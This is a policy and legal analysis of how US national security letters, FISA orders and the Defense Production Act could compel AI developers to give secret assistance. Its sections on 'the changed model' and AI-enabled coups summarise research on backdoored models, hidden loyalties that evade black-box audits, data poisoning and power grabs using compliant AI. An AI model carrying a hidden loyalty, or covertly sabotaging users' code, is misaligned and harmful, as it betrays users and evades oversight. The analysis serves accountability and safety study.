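# Legal powers that let states compel secret help from AI developers

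## What it means for a state to compel an AI developer in secret

Governments have long been able to order private companies to help with national security. A telephone company may have to hand over a customer's records, and a steel mill may have to fill a military contract ahead of its commercial ones. Compelled assistance is the general term for help that a company must give a government under legal penalty. Some laws add a non-disclosure order, or gag, which bans the company from revealing that it received an order or what the order contains.

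Governments might now want to compel help from developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Four powers bear on these developers most directly. A national security letter is an FBI demand for limited customer records that needs no judge's approval and usually bars the recipient from disclosing it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies make communications companies assist with surveillance, overseen by a court that sits in secret. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and protect its secrets.

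Like a telephone company, an AI developer holds information about its customers, often in the form of long and candid conversations. It also controls a product that does mental work for millions of people and that its engineers can retrain. This raises the question of whether anyone outside the government and the company could learn of government-directed misuse, meaning harmful or unlawful use of the model that a state carries out or orders, whether or not the developer agrees. Much compelled assistance is not misuse; a secret demand for a suspected bomber's chat logs, for example, can be entirely proper.

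### Compelled, contracted and voluntary help

Much of what AI developers do for governments involves no compulsion. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to run its models in the Pentagon's classified systems, and OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out some of the terms. The department may use the system for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI keeps control of its safety stack, the software that checks what goes into and comes out of a model, and it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. A company under a legal order cannot withdraw unless it wins in court. Contracted help can still be hard for outsiders to examine. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had released only snippets of the deal, so nobody outside could check the company's account.

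A developer can refuse to give voluntary help without legal penalty, and such help needs no contract of sale. A 2026 US executive order relies on this kind of help. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), US security agencies could get an early look at the most cyber-capable models but would have no authority to approve or block a launch.

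In practice the categories overlap. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the developer Anthropic over its limits on military use, Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, observed that Hegseth did not need to win in court, because a credible threat might by itself change the company's behaviour. The early-access scheme also soon became stricter. Six weeks after the Tech Times article, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, described a de facto licensing system whose framework the administration had not published.

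Officials may not need to threaten a developer to get its help. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a think-tank commentary, points out that developers depend on the executive branch for contracts, chip export licences and lenient antitrust enforcement. Firms in that position learn to anticipate what officials want. The commentary cites as a precedent the Biden White House's pressure on social media platforms to remove posts during the pandemic. Two lower courts found that this pressure was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, and did not decide whether the pressure was unconstitutional.

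Even a search that found every secret order would miss some state influence, because a developer that gives in to a threat, or acts on a guess about what officials want, can truthfully say it never received an order.

### Three questions and six demands

To assess a formal power, it helps to ask whom the government can order, what it can demand, and whom the company may tell.

Legislators wrote much of surveillance law with telephone and email providers in mind, so it is legally unclear whether a chatbot company counts as one. A government might demand anything from a customer's email address to a rebuilt model, and a law that clearly allows the first may not allow the second. Gags can also differ in whom they let the company tell, which might include its lawyers, the engineers who carry out the order, a court, a legislative committee, the person whose data the government wants, and the public.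 A gag that lets a judge review the order gives a better chance of catching abuse than one that lets nobody see it.

For an AI developer, the possible demands fall into six kinds.

| Demand | Example |
|---|---|
| User records | The FBI asks for the name, email address and payment details behind a chatbot account. |
| User conversations | An intelligence agency obtains everything a suspect typed into a chatbot, with the replies and any uploaded files. |
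| Priority access to a model | Computing capacity runs short, and the developer must serve the military before its commercial customers. |
| Access without the developer's usage limits | A defence ministry gets the standard model, minus the contract clause that forbids mass surveillance. |
| A changed model | The developer must retrain its model so that it writes subtly insecure code for certain users. |
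| Withholding a model from others | The developer must cut off every foreign customer. |

The older surveillance laws fit user records and user conversations fairly well. In its report on government requests for the second half of 2025, OpenAI divides data in much the same way, into "non-content" data, such as names and transaction histories, and the "content" that passes between a user and OpenAI's services. Priority access also has a long history. Rozenshtein treats it as the routine use of the Defense Production Act, since the government gets a product that everyone else can already buy. Access without usage limits is more open to dispute. The government can argue that this is the same product on different terms, and the developer can reply that it sells no such product to anybody. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, so the legal case for demanding one is weaker.

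The demands also differ in how easily an outsider might notice them. Withholding a model is hard to hide from the customers who lose it. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from two models, the company had to switch them off for everyone, and it published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day. Priority access might slow the service for other customers, but slow service has many other possible explanations. A copied conversation looks the same to the user as any other. A changed model can serve millions of people and still give nearly all of them the answers they expect.

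### The changed model

Writers on AI misuse worry most about that last possibility. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes three versions of it, from easiest to hardest to detect. A tester can find a systematic political bias by asking the model enough political questions. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a phrase or signs that it is working on a particular agency's software, and then does something harmful. A model with a secret loyalty would need no trigger. It would advance one party's interests whenever it could and conceal that it was doing so. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the awareness and agency for this, but they think that may soon change. Backdoors are already feasible. The paper cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

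Their list of likely attackers consists of hostile nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist groups. It omits a developer's own government acting through a legal order, which would avoid some of the obstacles they describe. For example, in the later stages of training, a developer refines a model on mostly private data. A foreign agency that wants to tamper there has to recruit or hack an insider, while a government with an enforceable order can compel insiders to help.

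Several of the proposed defences are weaker against state compulsion because they rely on the company or the government. The company runs the access controls and the tamper-proof logs, and Banerjee and Aarne want US intelligence agencies to help test them. The Foundation for American Innovation commentary objects that every institution now able to evaluate frontier models sits inside the executive branch, which has much less reason to catch a model loyal to itself than one loyal to China or to the developer's chief executive.

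Independent testers would also struggle to detect a hidden loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers deliberately trained models to have one, then tried to detect it from the models' behaviour alone. They mostly failed, though they did better when they knew whom the model served. Checking the training data reliably identified the planted examples, but under a secret order, the company that planted them would hold that data.

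### Why a developer's safeguards do not reveal an order

AI developers look for misuse by screening accounts, setting usage policies and monitoring traffic. Anthropic, for instance, required customer data for its Fable 5 model to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get round the model's restrictions. But these measures are aimed at customers, and under a secret order the developer itself carries out the act that somebody might want to detect.

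If an agency demands a user's conversations, account screening will not flag the copying, because the company's staff do it from the company's own systems. A 30-day archive gives them more to copy. If the agency demands the model without usage limits, the order sets aside the usage policy, which is a contract term, so no use can breach it. If the agency demands a changed model, the engineers who would normally investigate strange behaviour may be the ones who trained it in.

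Monitoring looks more promising where a government uses a model through the developer's own servers. OpenAI says its Pentagon deployment lets it verify independently that the department respects the agreed limits, through classifiers (programs that flag suspect requests) and engineers with security clearances. An OpenAI employee might then see evidence of misuse, but the public would not, because people with clearances have a duty not to disclose classified information. The monitoring also lasts only as long as the government allows it. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI accepts that there are highly sensitive environments "where our visibility may appropriately be limited". Elsewhere OpenAI has written that it "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it". That is a defensible view of a private company's role, but it leaves public bodies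 to detect misuse, and some of them belong to the same government.

### The fear of a power grab and the case for secrecy

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the best-known explanation of why a compliant AI model would add much to the danger from governments that already have armies and spies. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, from soldiers to clerks, any of whom can refuse. If AI systems can do the work, a small group no longer needs their consent. The paper singles out AI systems that are loyal to a leader instead of an institution, loyalties hidden inside apparently neutral systems, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), on the models that developers use in-house, similarly warns that power could concentrate undetected if a company's internal governance failed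 to detect the problem and report it.

Compelled assistance would give a sitting government a way to do all of this. It could order the developer to change a model, or take unrestricted access for itself while withholding the model from everyone else. This argument assumes sufficiently capable systems, and it depends on how far AI can replace soldiers and officials. The law would also have to be read very broadly, or fail to prevent such orders. An order to make a model personally loyal to a president would be very hard to justify under a national defence statute, but a gag could keep the order from the people most likely to point that out.

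The official case for secrecy starts from ordinary surveillance, where disclosure can warn the target. A spy who learns that the FBI has approached his email provider will stop using the account and may destroy evidence. The US government argues that even the total number of demands a company receives can help him, because it suggests which services the authorities watch. Twitter challenged this argument in court after the FBI classified the number of national security demands the company had received in the second half of 2013. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland*, a federal appeals court ruled for the government even though it applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in US free-speech law. Judge Daniel Bress wrote that publication risked showing foreign adversaries "what is being surveilled and what is not being surveilled" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The judges relied partly on classified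 declarations, so the public cannot assess all their reasons.

The same reasoning applies easily to a terrorist who plans an attack with a chatbot's help. It also applies to some extent to military uses of AI. Banerjee and Aarne note that if North Korea learned that the US government was deploying AI agents, it would have a strong incentive to plant backdoors in them. The case for secrecy is much weaker when a state orders a developer to alter a model that millions of people use, because there is no single suspect to tip off and the gag mostly hides the order from the model's users.

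### What kinds of evidence exist

Evidence of how governments use these powers comes from statutes, court rulings, published counts, documented cases and technical tests of models, plus whatever employees and official overseers may disclose. All of it is incomplete. Statutes show what a government may demand, not what it has demanded. Published counts come in wide ranges, or reporting bands: OpenAI's total for national security demands in the second half of 2025 is 0–249, which is compatible with none. Rulings can stay hidden for long periods, and in November 2026 EPIC, a US privacy group, was suing for a FISA Court opinion on "major compliance problems" in a surveillance programme. Individual cases tend to surface because a company fought, an employee leaked or the order carried no gag. If a company obeys and everyone involved keeps quiet, there is no public record. The known cases are therefore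 a biased sample and cannot be scaled up to estimate the rest.

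## What US law says: national security letters and FISA orders

Congress passed FISA in 1978 and the main statute on national security letters in 1986. How far either law applies to an AI developer depends on how terms such as "toll billing records" and "electronic communication service" apply to a product that writes its own replies to customers.

### How a national security letter works

Several statutes authorise national security letters, some of them for banks and credit bureaus. Section 2709 of title 18 of the U.S. Code is the one for online services. These letters don't need a judge's approval. The FBI director can sign them or delegate the job to a deputy assistant director at headquarters or the special agent in charge of a field office.

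The signer of a national security letter must certify in writing that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation into international terrorism or foreign spying. An investigation of an American cannot be based solely on activity that the First Amendment protects. Since 2015, the letter must also identify a particular person, entity, telephone number or account. The FBI therefore could not use one letter to get the names of everybody who asked a chatbot about explosives last month.

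The FBI can obtain four things under this section: a customer's name, address, length of service, and local and long-distance toll billing records. It has asked for more by relying on the phrase "electronic communication transactional records", which appears elsewhere in the section. In 2008 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the FBI can obtain only the four listed items, though it accepted that "toll billing records" can include the online equivalent of a phone bill.

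A national security letter plainly covers the name, address and joining date on a chatbot account. A developer that charges business customers by usage also keeps a log of each request, and the FBI could argue that this log resembles a phone bill. Prompts, replies and uploaded files are content, which a letter cannot obtain. The automatic titles that many chatbots give conversations are harder to classify, because a title like "Symptoms of nerve agent exposure" reveals much of what the user typed. A payment card number is not on the statute's list, although the FBI can send the bank a different kind of letter.

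If the company refuses, the FBI cannot punish it directly. The attorney general has to ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the company is in contempt only if it disobeys that order. The company can also go to court first, and under section 3511 of the same title, a judge may change or cancel a demand that is "unreasonable, oppressive, or otherwise unlawful".

To impose a gag, an FBI official of the rank required to sign the demand must separately certify that disclosure may endanger national security, interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations, or endanger somebody's life or safety. "May" is a low bar, and the same person can sign both the demand and the certification. Once the gag is in place, the company and its officers, employees and agents must not tell anybody that the FBI sought or obtained the records.

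The statute lets the company tell only the people it needs in order to comply, a lawyer whose advice it wants, and anyone else the FBI permits. The gag then binds those people too. The FBI can ask the company who they are, except for the lawyers. At an AI developer, the engineer who pulls the account records would know about the letter, but a colleague on the safety team who has no part in complying would not, nor would the account holder or an outside organisation that tests the company's models.

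A company that objects to the gag can file a petition or notify the government that it wants court review. The government then has 30 days to apply for a court order, and the gag stays in force during the process. Congress adopted this procedure after a court found fault with an earlier version. The judge must uphold the gag if there is "reason to believe" that disclosure may cause one of the listed harms, and can examine the government's evidence without showing it to the company.

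In 2015, Congress also told the attorney general to arrange periodic reviews of these gags. Under the resulting FBI procedures, agents review a gag three years after the full investigation began and again when the investigation closes, and they lift it unless the facts still justify it. The procedures schedule no further reviews, so a gag left in place after the last one can continue indefinitely unless the company challenges it.

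Someone who knowingly breaks the gag in order to obstruct an investigation or a court case faces up to five years in prison. An employee who went to a newspaper purely to expose an abuse might argue that they did not intend to obstruct anything. That defence would be risky, and it would not help against contempt if a court had already ordered silence. Some outsiders still learn how the letters are used, because the FBI must report on them twice a year to the intelligence and judiciary committees of Congress.

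### Court orders under Titles I and III of FISA

The government needs a stronger power to obtain conversations. Title I of FISA covers electronic surveillance inside the United States. Title III covers physical searches, which the government interprets to include copying stored data, such as emails on a server. For a chatbot, Title I would suit intercepting conversations as they happen, and Title III would suit copying the saved history.

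*The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, lists what a Title I application must contain. After the attorney general approves it, a federal officer submits the application to a FISA Court judge, who hears only the government's side. The officer must identify or describe the target and swear to the facts that make the target a foreign power or an agent of one. The officer must also describe the communications the government wants, how long the surveillance will last, and how the agency will limit what it collects about Americans.

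Before approving the surveillance, the judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target is using, or is about to use, the facility to be monitored. For a chatbot, that facility would presumably be an account. "Foreign power" includes foreign governments and international terrorist groups. As with national security letters, activity that the First Amendment protects cannot be the sole ground for treating an American as a foreign agent. The president can also authorise surveillance through the attorney general without a court order, but only on channels that foreign powers alone use or on property they openly control, which would exclude a commercial chatbot.

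Section 1805(c)(2)(B) of title 50 lets the court compel a company's help. If the government asks, the court orders a named carrier, landlord, custodian or "other specified person" to provide any information, facilities or "technical assistance" needed for the surveillance. The helper must keep the surveillance secret and interfere as little as possible with the target's service. The government pays for the help, and any records the helper keeps about it must be held under security procedures approved by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. Nobody can sue the helper for doing what the order requires. Title III of FISA has a similar clause for searches.

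ZwillGen's *FISC-R Rules that Unnamed Company Is Not Subject to FISA Section 702* (2023), a law firm's analysis, describes these assistance clauses as broader than the one in Section 702, which binds only communication providers. An AI developer served under Title I could not avoid the order by arguing that a chatbot is unlike a telephone company, because the words "other specified person" cover any company the court names.

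Secrecy is also stricter under Title I than for a national security letter. Title I doesn't list people the company may tell or set a schedule for reviewing the secrecy requirement. The government must tell the target if it plans to use the evidence against them in a trial or other proceeding, but most intelligence targets never face one.

### How Section 702 works

Under Title I, a judge has to consider every target. Congress removed that requirement for foreigners abroad when it added Section 702 in 2008. Section 702 expired in June 2026, but orders already issued remain in force, so its rules still govern much surveillance.

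Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification containing their procedures for choosing targets, handling what they collect about Americans and searching the results. The FISA Court either approves it for up to a year or orders them to fix it, though in an emergency they can begin collecting before the court rules. After approval, the agencies pick individual targets themselves. They need to show only that they reasonably believe the person is a foreigner abroad and that they are seeking foreign intelligence, not that the person is anyone's agent.

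The term "foreign intelligence information" is broad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), it covers attacks, sabotage, terrorism, weapons proliferation and spying, as well as information about a foreign power that relates to US foreign affairs. Congress added drug trafficking in 2024. Under the foreign affairs part of the definition, an aide who uses an American chatbot to draft a European minister's negotiating positions could be a lawful target without having done anything wrong.

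The officials then send the company a directive, a written order to immediately provide all the information, facilities or assistance needed for the collection. The company must protect the collection's secrecy and disrupt the target's service as little as possible. As under Title I, the government pays the company, and nobody can sue it for complying.

Title 50 of the U.S. Code bars the agencies from intentionally targeting anyone in the United States or any American abroad. They also may not target a foreigner in order to watch a particular person in the United States, or collect messages merely because the text refers to a target, which is known as "abouts" collection. The ban on "abouts" collection is particularly important for AI developers because they already run software that scans conversations for signs of misuse. A directive could not lawfully require a developer to run that software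 on every user's chats and hand over the ones that mention a target.

A company that thinks a directive is unlawful can petition the FISA Court, and a judge initially reviews the petition within five days of getting it. If the challenge is not frivolous, the judge is supposed to decide it within 30 days. The judge can change or cancel the directive only if it violates the statute or is otherwise unlawful. If the company refuses to comply, the attorney general can ask the court to compel it. Disobeying the resulting order is contempt, and the statute sets no maximum on the fines the court can impose. Either side can appeal to the Court of Review and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

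### Whether an AI company counts as a provider

Only an "electronic communication service provider" has to obey a directive. The definition in the U.S. Code lists these kinds of business:

- telecommunications carriers
- electronic communication services, which let users send or receive communications
- remote computing services, which offer the public storage or processing
- other communication service providers with access to communications as they travel or sit in storage
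- any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications

Congress added the last item in April 2024. The year before, a company whose name is still secret had persuaded the Court of Review that it was not a provider, and that the test must be applied to each service separately. The new item is so wide because it covers "any other service provider", while the older catch-all covers only "any other communication service provider". The exceptions are for places such as hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants, none of which resembles an AI company.

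The definition also covers a provider's officers, employees and agents and, since 2024, its "custodians". Read literally, it would let the government serve a directive on a single engineer. The role of the company's management in that case is unclear.

A chatbot company can argue that it is not an electronic communication service because its users exchange text only with the company's own software. Courts have generally not treated a business as a communication service merely because customers write to it through its website. The argument fails for any feature that lets several people talk to one another, such as a group chat. It is also weak against the remote computing category, because the company sells processing to the public, and weaker still against the 2024 addition, because the company has access to servers that store what its users write. A chatbot company would therefore probably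 have to obey a Section 702 directive, though no published ruling has decided the point.

The same company has a better chance of challenging a national security letter. Section 2709 covers wire and electronic communication services, but not remote computing services or the newer categories. A developer could plausibly be subject to a directive for a foreigner's conversations and still be able to dispute a letter for only that person's name.

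A model API, the channel through which other businesses send requests to a model from their own software, is harder to call a communication service. An accounting firm that has a model sort its invoices is buying computation. The API is therefore easy to classify as a remote computing service if anyone can sign up for it, but the classification is less clear if the developer sells it only to selected customers. The 2024 category again covers most of the remaining cases. The bigger obstacle is practical, because the developer may know only which business sent a request, not which of that business's users typed it. An agency might therefore do better to send its order to the business that runs the app.

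The cloud host, which owns or operates the computers that the model runs on, is the clearest case. It sells storage and processing to the public, and even a data centre that only houses other firms' machines arguably has access to the equipment. An agency might be able to get a developer's traffic from the host without involving the developer, who could then truthfully say that it had received no order. Encryption between the developer and its host would make this harder, but the prompt must be readable somewhere for the model to answer it. Ordinary chatbots therefore cannot offer the protection of an end-to-end encrypted messaging service, which has no readable messages to hand over. Some developers use specialised hardware that hides prompts from the machine's operator, which might limit what a host could supply.

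While the 2024 bill was before the Senate, the Justice Department assured senators that it would apply the new category only to the type of company in the Court of Review case, although the wording permits broader use. A later administration could drop that assurance. Congress could also rewrite the definition, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a pending Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow it.

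### The repeal of June 2026 and what still binds

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date. The 2024 act set it at 20 April 2026, and two short extensions followed. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the House passed the second, for 45 days, by 261 votes to 111 after Republican defections had defeated longer extensions. On 11 June the House rejected a further extension by 198 votes to 218. AP (2026) described that vote as a protest against President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing finance regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. On 12 June 2026 the expiry clause repealed all of Title VII of FISA, including Section 702.

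Existing surveillance continued because, under the transition rules, any order, authorisation or directive issued under Title VII "shall continue in effect until the date of the expiration" of that document. The Congressional Research Service finds little support in the text for some commentators' suggestions that companies might now refuse to cooperate, or might worry that they had lost their immunity. The immunity continues for existing directives, companies can still challenge them, and the FISA Court can still enforce them through contempt. When a forerunner of Section 702 expired in 2008, the court held that similar wording kept the old directives in effect and left it with power to enforce them.

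It is less clear whether the agencies could send a first directive to an AI developer that had none on 12 June. The government could argue that the yearly authorisation is still in force and that Title VII, including the power to issue directives, continues to apply to it. The developer could answer that the rules preserve only directives already issued. The wording seems to favour the government, though not decisively.

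How long all this lasts depends on a classified court order. Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the FISA Court approved a one-year certification in March 2026. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked the administration to declassify the order within 15 days, but it remained unpublished. The expiry date usually given, 17 March 2027, is a calculation by the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, cited in the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The same article says collection could continue under a new certification, but according to the Congressional Research Service, that certification would require new legislation. Without new legislation, Title I applies once the current approval runs out, and the government must generally get a separate court order for each target.

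A return to Title I would probably reduce the number of people whose conversations an AI developer had to hand over, because the agencies could no longer add foreign users to a list without asking a judge. But whether a developer counts as a provider would matter much less, because a Title I order can compel help from any "specified person".

As another way to fill the gap, two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration in a letter of 6 June to draft an executive order authorising surveillance "if necessary". Such an order could direct the government's own agencies, but it could not by itself give companies the statute's immunity or expose them to its contempt penalties.

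Supporters of Section 702 hope to restore it through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported in mid-November that Senator Mike Rounds had described this plan openly. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wanted renewal before the new Congress because he expected it to produce "a very different 702". *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) described Senator Mark Warner as pushing for the same timetable. More than 25 civil society groups opposed using the defence bill. Section 702 was still lapsed when the anoni.net article appeared on 4 December, but the article's latest news on the bill was from 18 November, when negotiators had not settled the question.

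Much of the argument in Congress is about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages. A warrant requirement would not change what a company has to hand over, but a narrower definition of "provider" would.

### The six demands under both powers

Both powers exist to acquire information, and they fit the six kinds of demand accordingly.

| Demand | National security letter | FISA order or directive |
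|---|---|---|
| User records | Yes, from a short list | Yes, as part of surveillance of a target |
| User conversations | No | Yes, this is its main use |
| Priority access to a model | No | No |
| Access without the developer's usage limits | No | No clear basis |
| A changed model | No | Disputed, and at most to carry out surveillance |
| Withholding a model from others | No | No |

The fourth row needs some explanation. An agency with thousands of a target's conversations might want the developer's best model to summarise them, without any rule against surveillance work. It could argue that the model is one of the "facilities" it needs. But the developer's duty is to help accomplish the surveillance, and analysing the results is a later step that the agency can do with software it buys elsewhere. The case for priority access is weaker still, because neither law lets the government reserve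 a developer's computers for general military use or tell the developer which customers to turn away.

Neither the national security letter statutes nor FISA plainly authorises the government to make a developer retrain its model for a purpose other than surveillance. A national security letter's duty to hand over a name and address cannot be read to include engineering work. Whether FISA could require such work is more open to argument.

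### Whether "technical assistance" could include changing a model

A government lawyer who wanted a developer to change its model would probably start from Title I of FISA, under which the court can demand "all" necessary technical assistance. Telephone companies have long had to reconfigure their equipment to make wiretaps work, so the idea that assistance can include altering a product is not new. FISA's definition of electronic surveillance also includes installing a device to monitor someone.

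If a judge has found probable cause that a user is a foreign spy, the government's lawyer could ask the court to make the developer route that user's account to a modified version of the model. This version might keep conversations that the user believes he has deleted, or ask friendly follow-up questions about his travel plans. More aggressively, it might write code with a hidden flaw that agents could use to get into his computer. The insecure code would then be a means of carrying out the surveillance. Title III offers further support, because its definition of a physical search includes the "alteration" of information or property, and the target need only use the property.

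This argument is serious, and a secret court might accept some of it. Keeping deleted chats is the easiest part to defend, since it resembles ordinary wiretapping. The insecure code is much harder to defend. The help must be "necessary", which is difficult to show if agents could hack the computer some other way. The developer must also interfere as little as possible with the target's service, and sabotaging his code interferes drastically. If the target shares the code, the flaw spreads to people about whom no judge has made any finding.

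Even if a court accepted every step, the government could use the power only against a target and only to collect foreign intelligence. An order to tilt a model's political answers for millions of voters, or to make the model loyal to a president, would collect no intelligence. The government would have to misdescribe the purpose of either change to bring it within FISA.

The wording is an imperfect guarantee because the FISA Court interprets it in private. The court once accepted that the phone records of nearly all Americans were "relevant" to terrorism investigations, and the public learned of this only through a leak in 2013. The court can appoint an outside lawyer to argue against a novel reading of the law, but only if the question comes before it. Under Title I, a judge signs the order that compels the company's help, whereas under Section 702 the court approves the yearly certification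 and officials then write the directives. An improper demand in a directive would normally reach a judge only if the company challenged it or refused to obey.

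## What US law says: the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is mainly about supplies, unlike national security letters and FISA orders, which exist to gather information. Congress passed it in September 1950 to equip the country for the Korean War, and it originally let the president requisition private property and cap prices and wages. Congress let those powers lapse after the war, as Levin (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. The president therefore can't use the Act to seize a developer's model, but he can still order goods and services from the developer, direct who gets them, and demand information.

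### The two powers in Title I

Section 101(a) of the Act gives the president a priorities power and an allocations power. The priorities power lets him make a company accept a contract and perform it ahead of its other work. The allocations power lets him decide who gets which goods, services and facilities, and attach whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. During the Korean War, the government used allocations to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. According to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, the government has barely used allocations since.

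To use the priorities power, the president needs to find only that the contract is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and that the company is capable of performing it. The Act defines national defence to include energy, space, homeland security and critical infrastructure. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used Title I to issue 515 priority orders and contracts in about three months after the hurricanes of 2017, and the Biden administration used it in 2022 to respond to a shortage of infant formula.

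The test is stricter if the government wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption to civilian supply. Section 101(b) requires these findings only for controls on civilian distribution, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them as conditions for any use of Title I.

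A 2012 executive order delegates the president's Title I powers to six cabinet secretaries, each responsible for certain resources. AI models would fall to the secretary of commerce, who is responsible for all resources not assigned to another secretary. Officials can use the powers only for a programme that the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security has approved in writing. The order does not require that secretary to publish the approval.

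### How a rated order works

Most orders under Title I follow Commerce Department regulations in part 700 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A rated order is a contract or purchase order that includes a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature, and a statement certifying that it is for national defence. Orders rated DO take precedence over unrated orders, and orders rated DX, which are for the most urgent programmes, take precedence over both.

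Suppose the Pentagon sends an AI developer a DO-rated order for a year's use of its best model. The developer has 15 working days to accept or reject it in writing (10 for a DX order). If it accepts and then runs short of computing capacity, it must serve the Pentagon before its commercial customers. If it needs extra capacity from a cloud host to fill the order, it must pass the rating on to the host, which must also give that order priority. The Pentagon pays for the service, but the developer can't charge it more than comparable customers or impose harsher terms on it.

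The regulations let suppliers refuse orders on several grounds. A company can turn down a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and it can reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". It can also refuse to supply something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years, which might protect a model that a developer uses internally but has never released. However, Commerce can direct the company to accept the order anyway. The company can ask Commerce for an exception for hardship, but it must normally keep complying while it waits for an answer.

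Wilfully disobeying a valid order is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is trivial for a frontier AI company, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction.

Under section 707 of the Act, companies are not liable for damages or penalties that result from obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. For example, a hospital could not win damages from an AI developer whose service slowed down because the Pentagon had taken the capacity. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) that section 707 gives companies only a defence, with no right to reimbursement. The case involved two manufacturers that had made the herbicide Agent Orange for the Vietnam War under contracts covered by the Act. They had helped pay for a settlement with veterans who blamed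 the herbicide for their illnesses, and sued the government to get the money back.

The Act's penalties and liability shield push a cautious company to obey, because its managers could face prosecution if it refuses a lawful order, and the company is largely safe from lawsuits even when the order it obeys is unlawful.

### The information power and the 2023 reporting rule

Title VII lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" if he considers it necessary to administer the Act. The Commerce Department generally uses this power to survey industries for weak points in supply.

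President Biden applied the Defense Production Act to AI in October 2023. In Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, he told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, very powerful models. The initial threshold was 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they protected them from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalised a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly.

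The public could read the order but not the reports it required. Section 705(d) prohibits disclosure of information collected under this power if the president deems it confidential or the company requests confidentiality, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. If a developer had reported that its model helped testers design a pathogen, the public might not have found out.

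Rozenshtein thinks this precedent would help both sides in a later dispute. A developer would find it harder to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. But a duty to report on a model is much milder than a duty to supply or rebuild one, and Republicans had called even the reporting requirement overreach.

### Priority access, looser terms and retraining

Rozenshtein wrote his analysis in February 2026, while Hegseth was threatening to use the Act because Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. He asks whether the Act can force a company to supply a product it doesn't already make and, separately, whether a particular demand is for an existing product or a new one.

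Priority access to the standard model raises neither problem, and the government regularly uses the Act this way, including for software.

Baker reports that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the broad view that the Act covers new products. They might point to April 2020, when the government used Title I for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors, a carmaker, for 30,000 ventilators. But General Motors had already agreed to build ventilators with a specialist manufacturer, so the contract is weak evidence of what the government could have forced an unwilling company to do. Baker reads the Act more narrowly. He argues that if Congress had meant to make companies supply unfamiliar products, the requirement "ought to be clearly stated in the law". The regulation that lets suppliers refuse orders for items they don't supply also supports his reading.

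A developer can also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before they accept that an agency has a power of vast economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government can reply that the Defense Production Act exists to direct private industry, so Congress has plainly authorised some compulsion. That reply is good for priority access, but it gets weaker as the demand moves further from the company's normal business.

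Access without the developer's usage limits is the most evenly balanced case, because the government can plausibly call the unrestricted model an existing product and the developer can plausibly call it a new one. A developer that had already given some trusted customers looser terms would struggle to argue that it was new.

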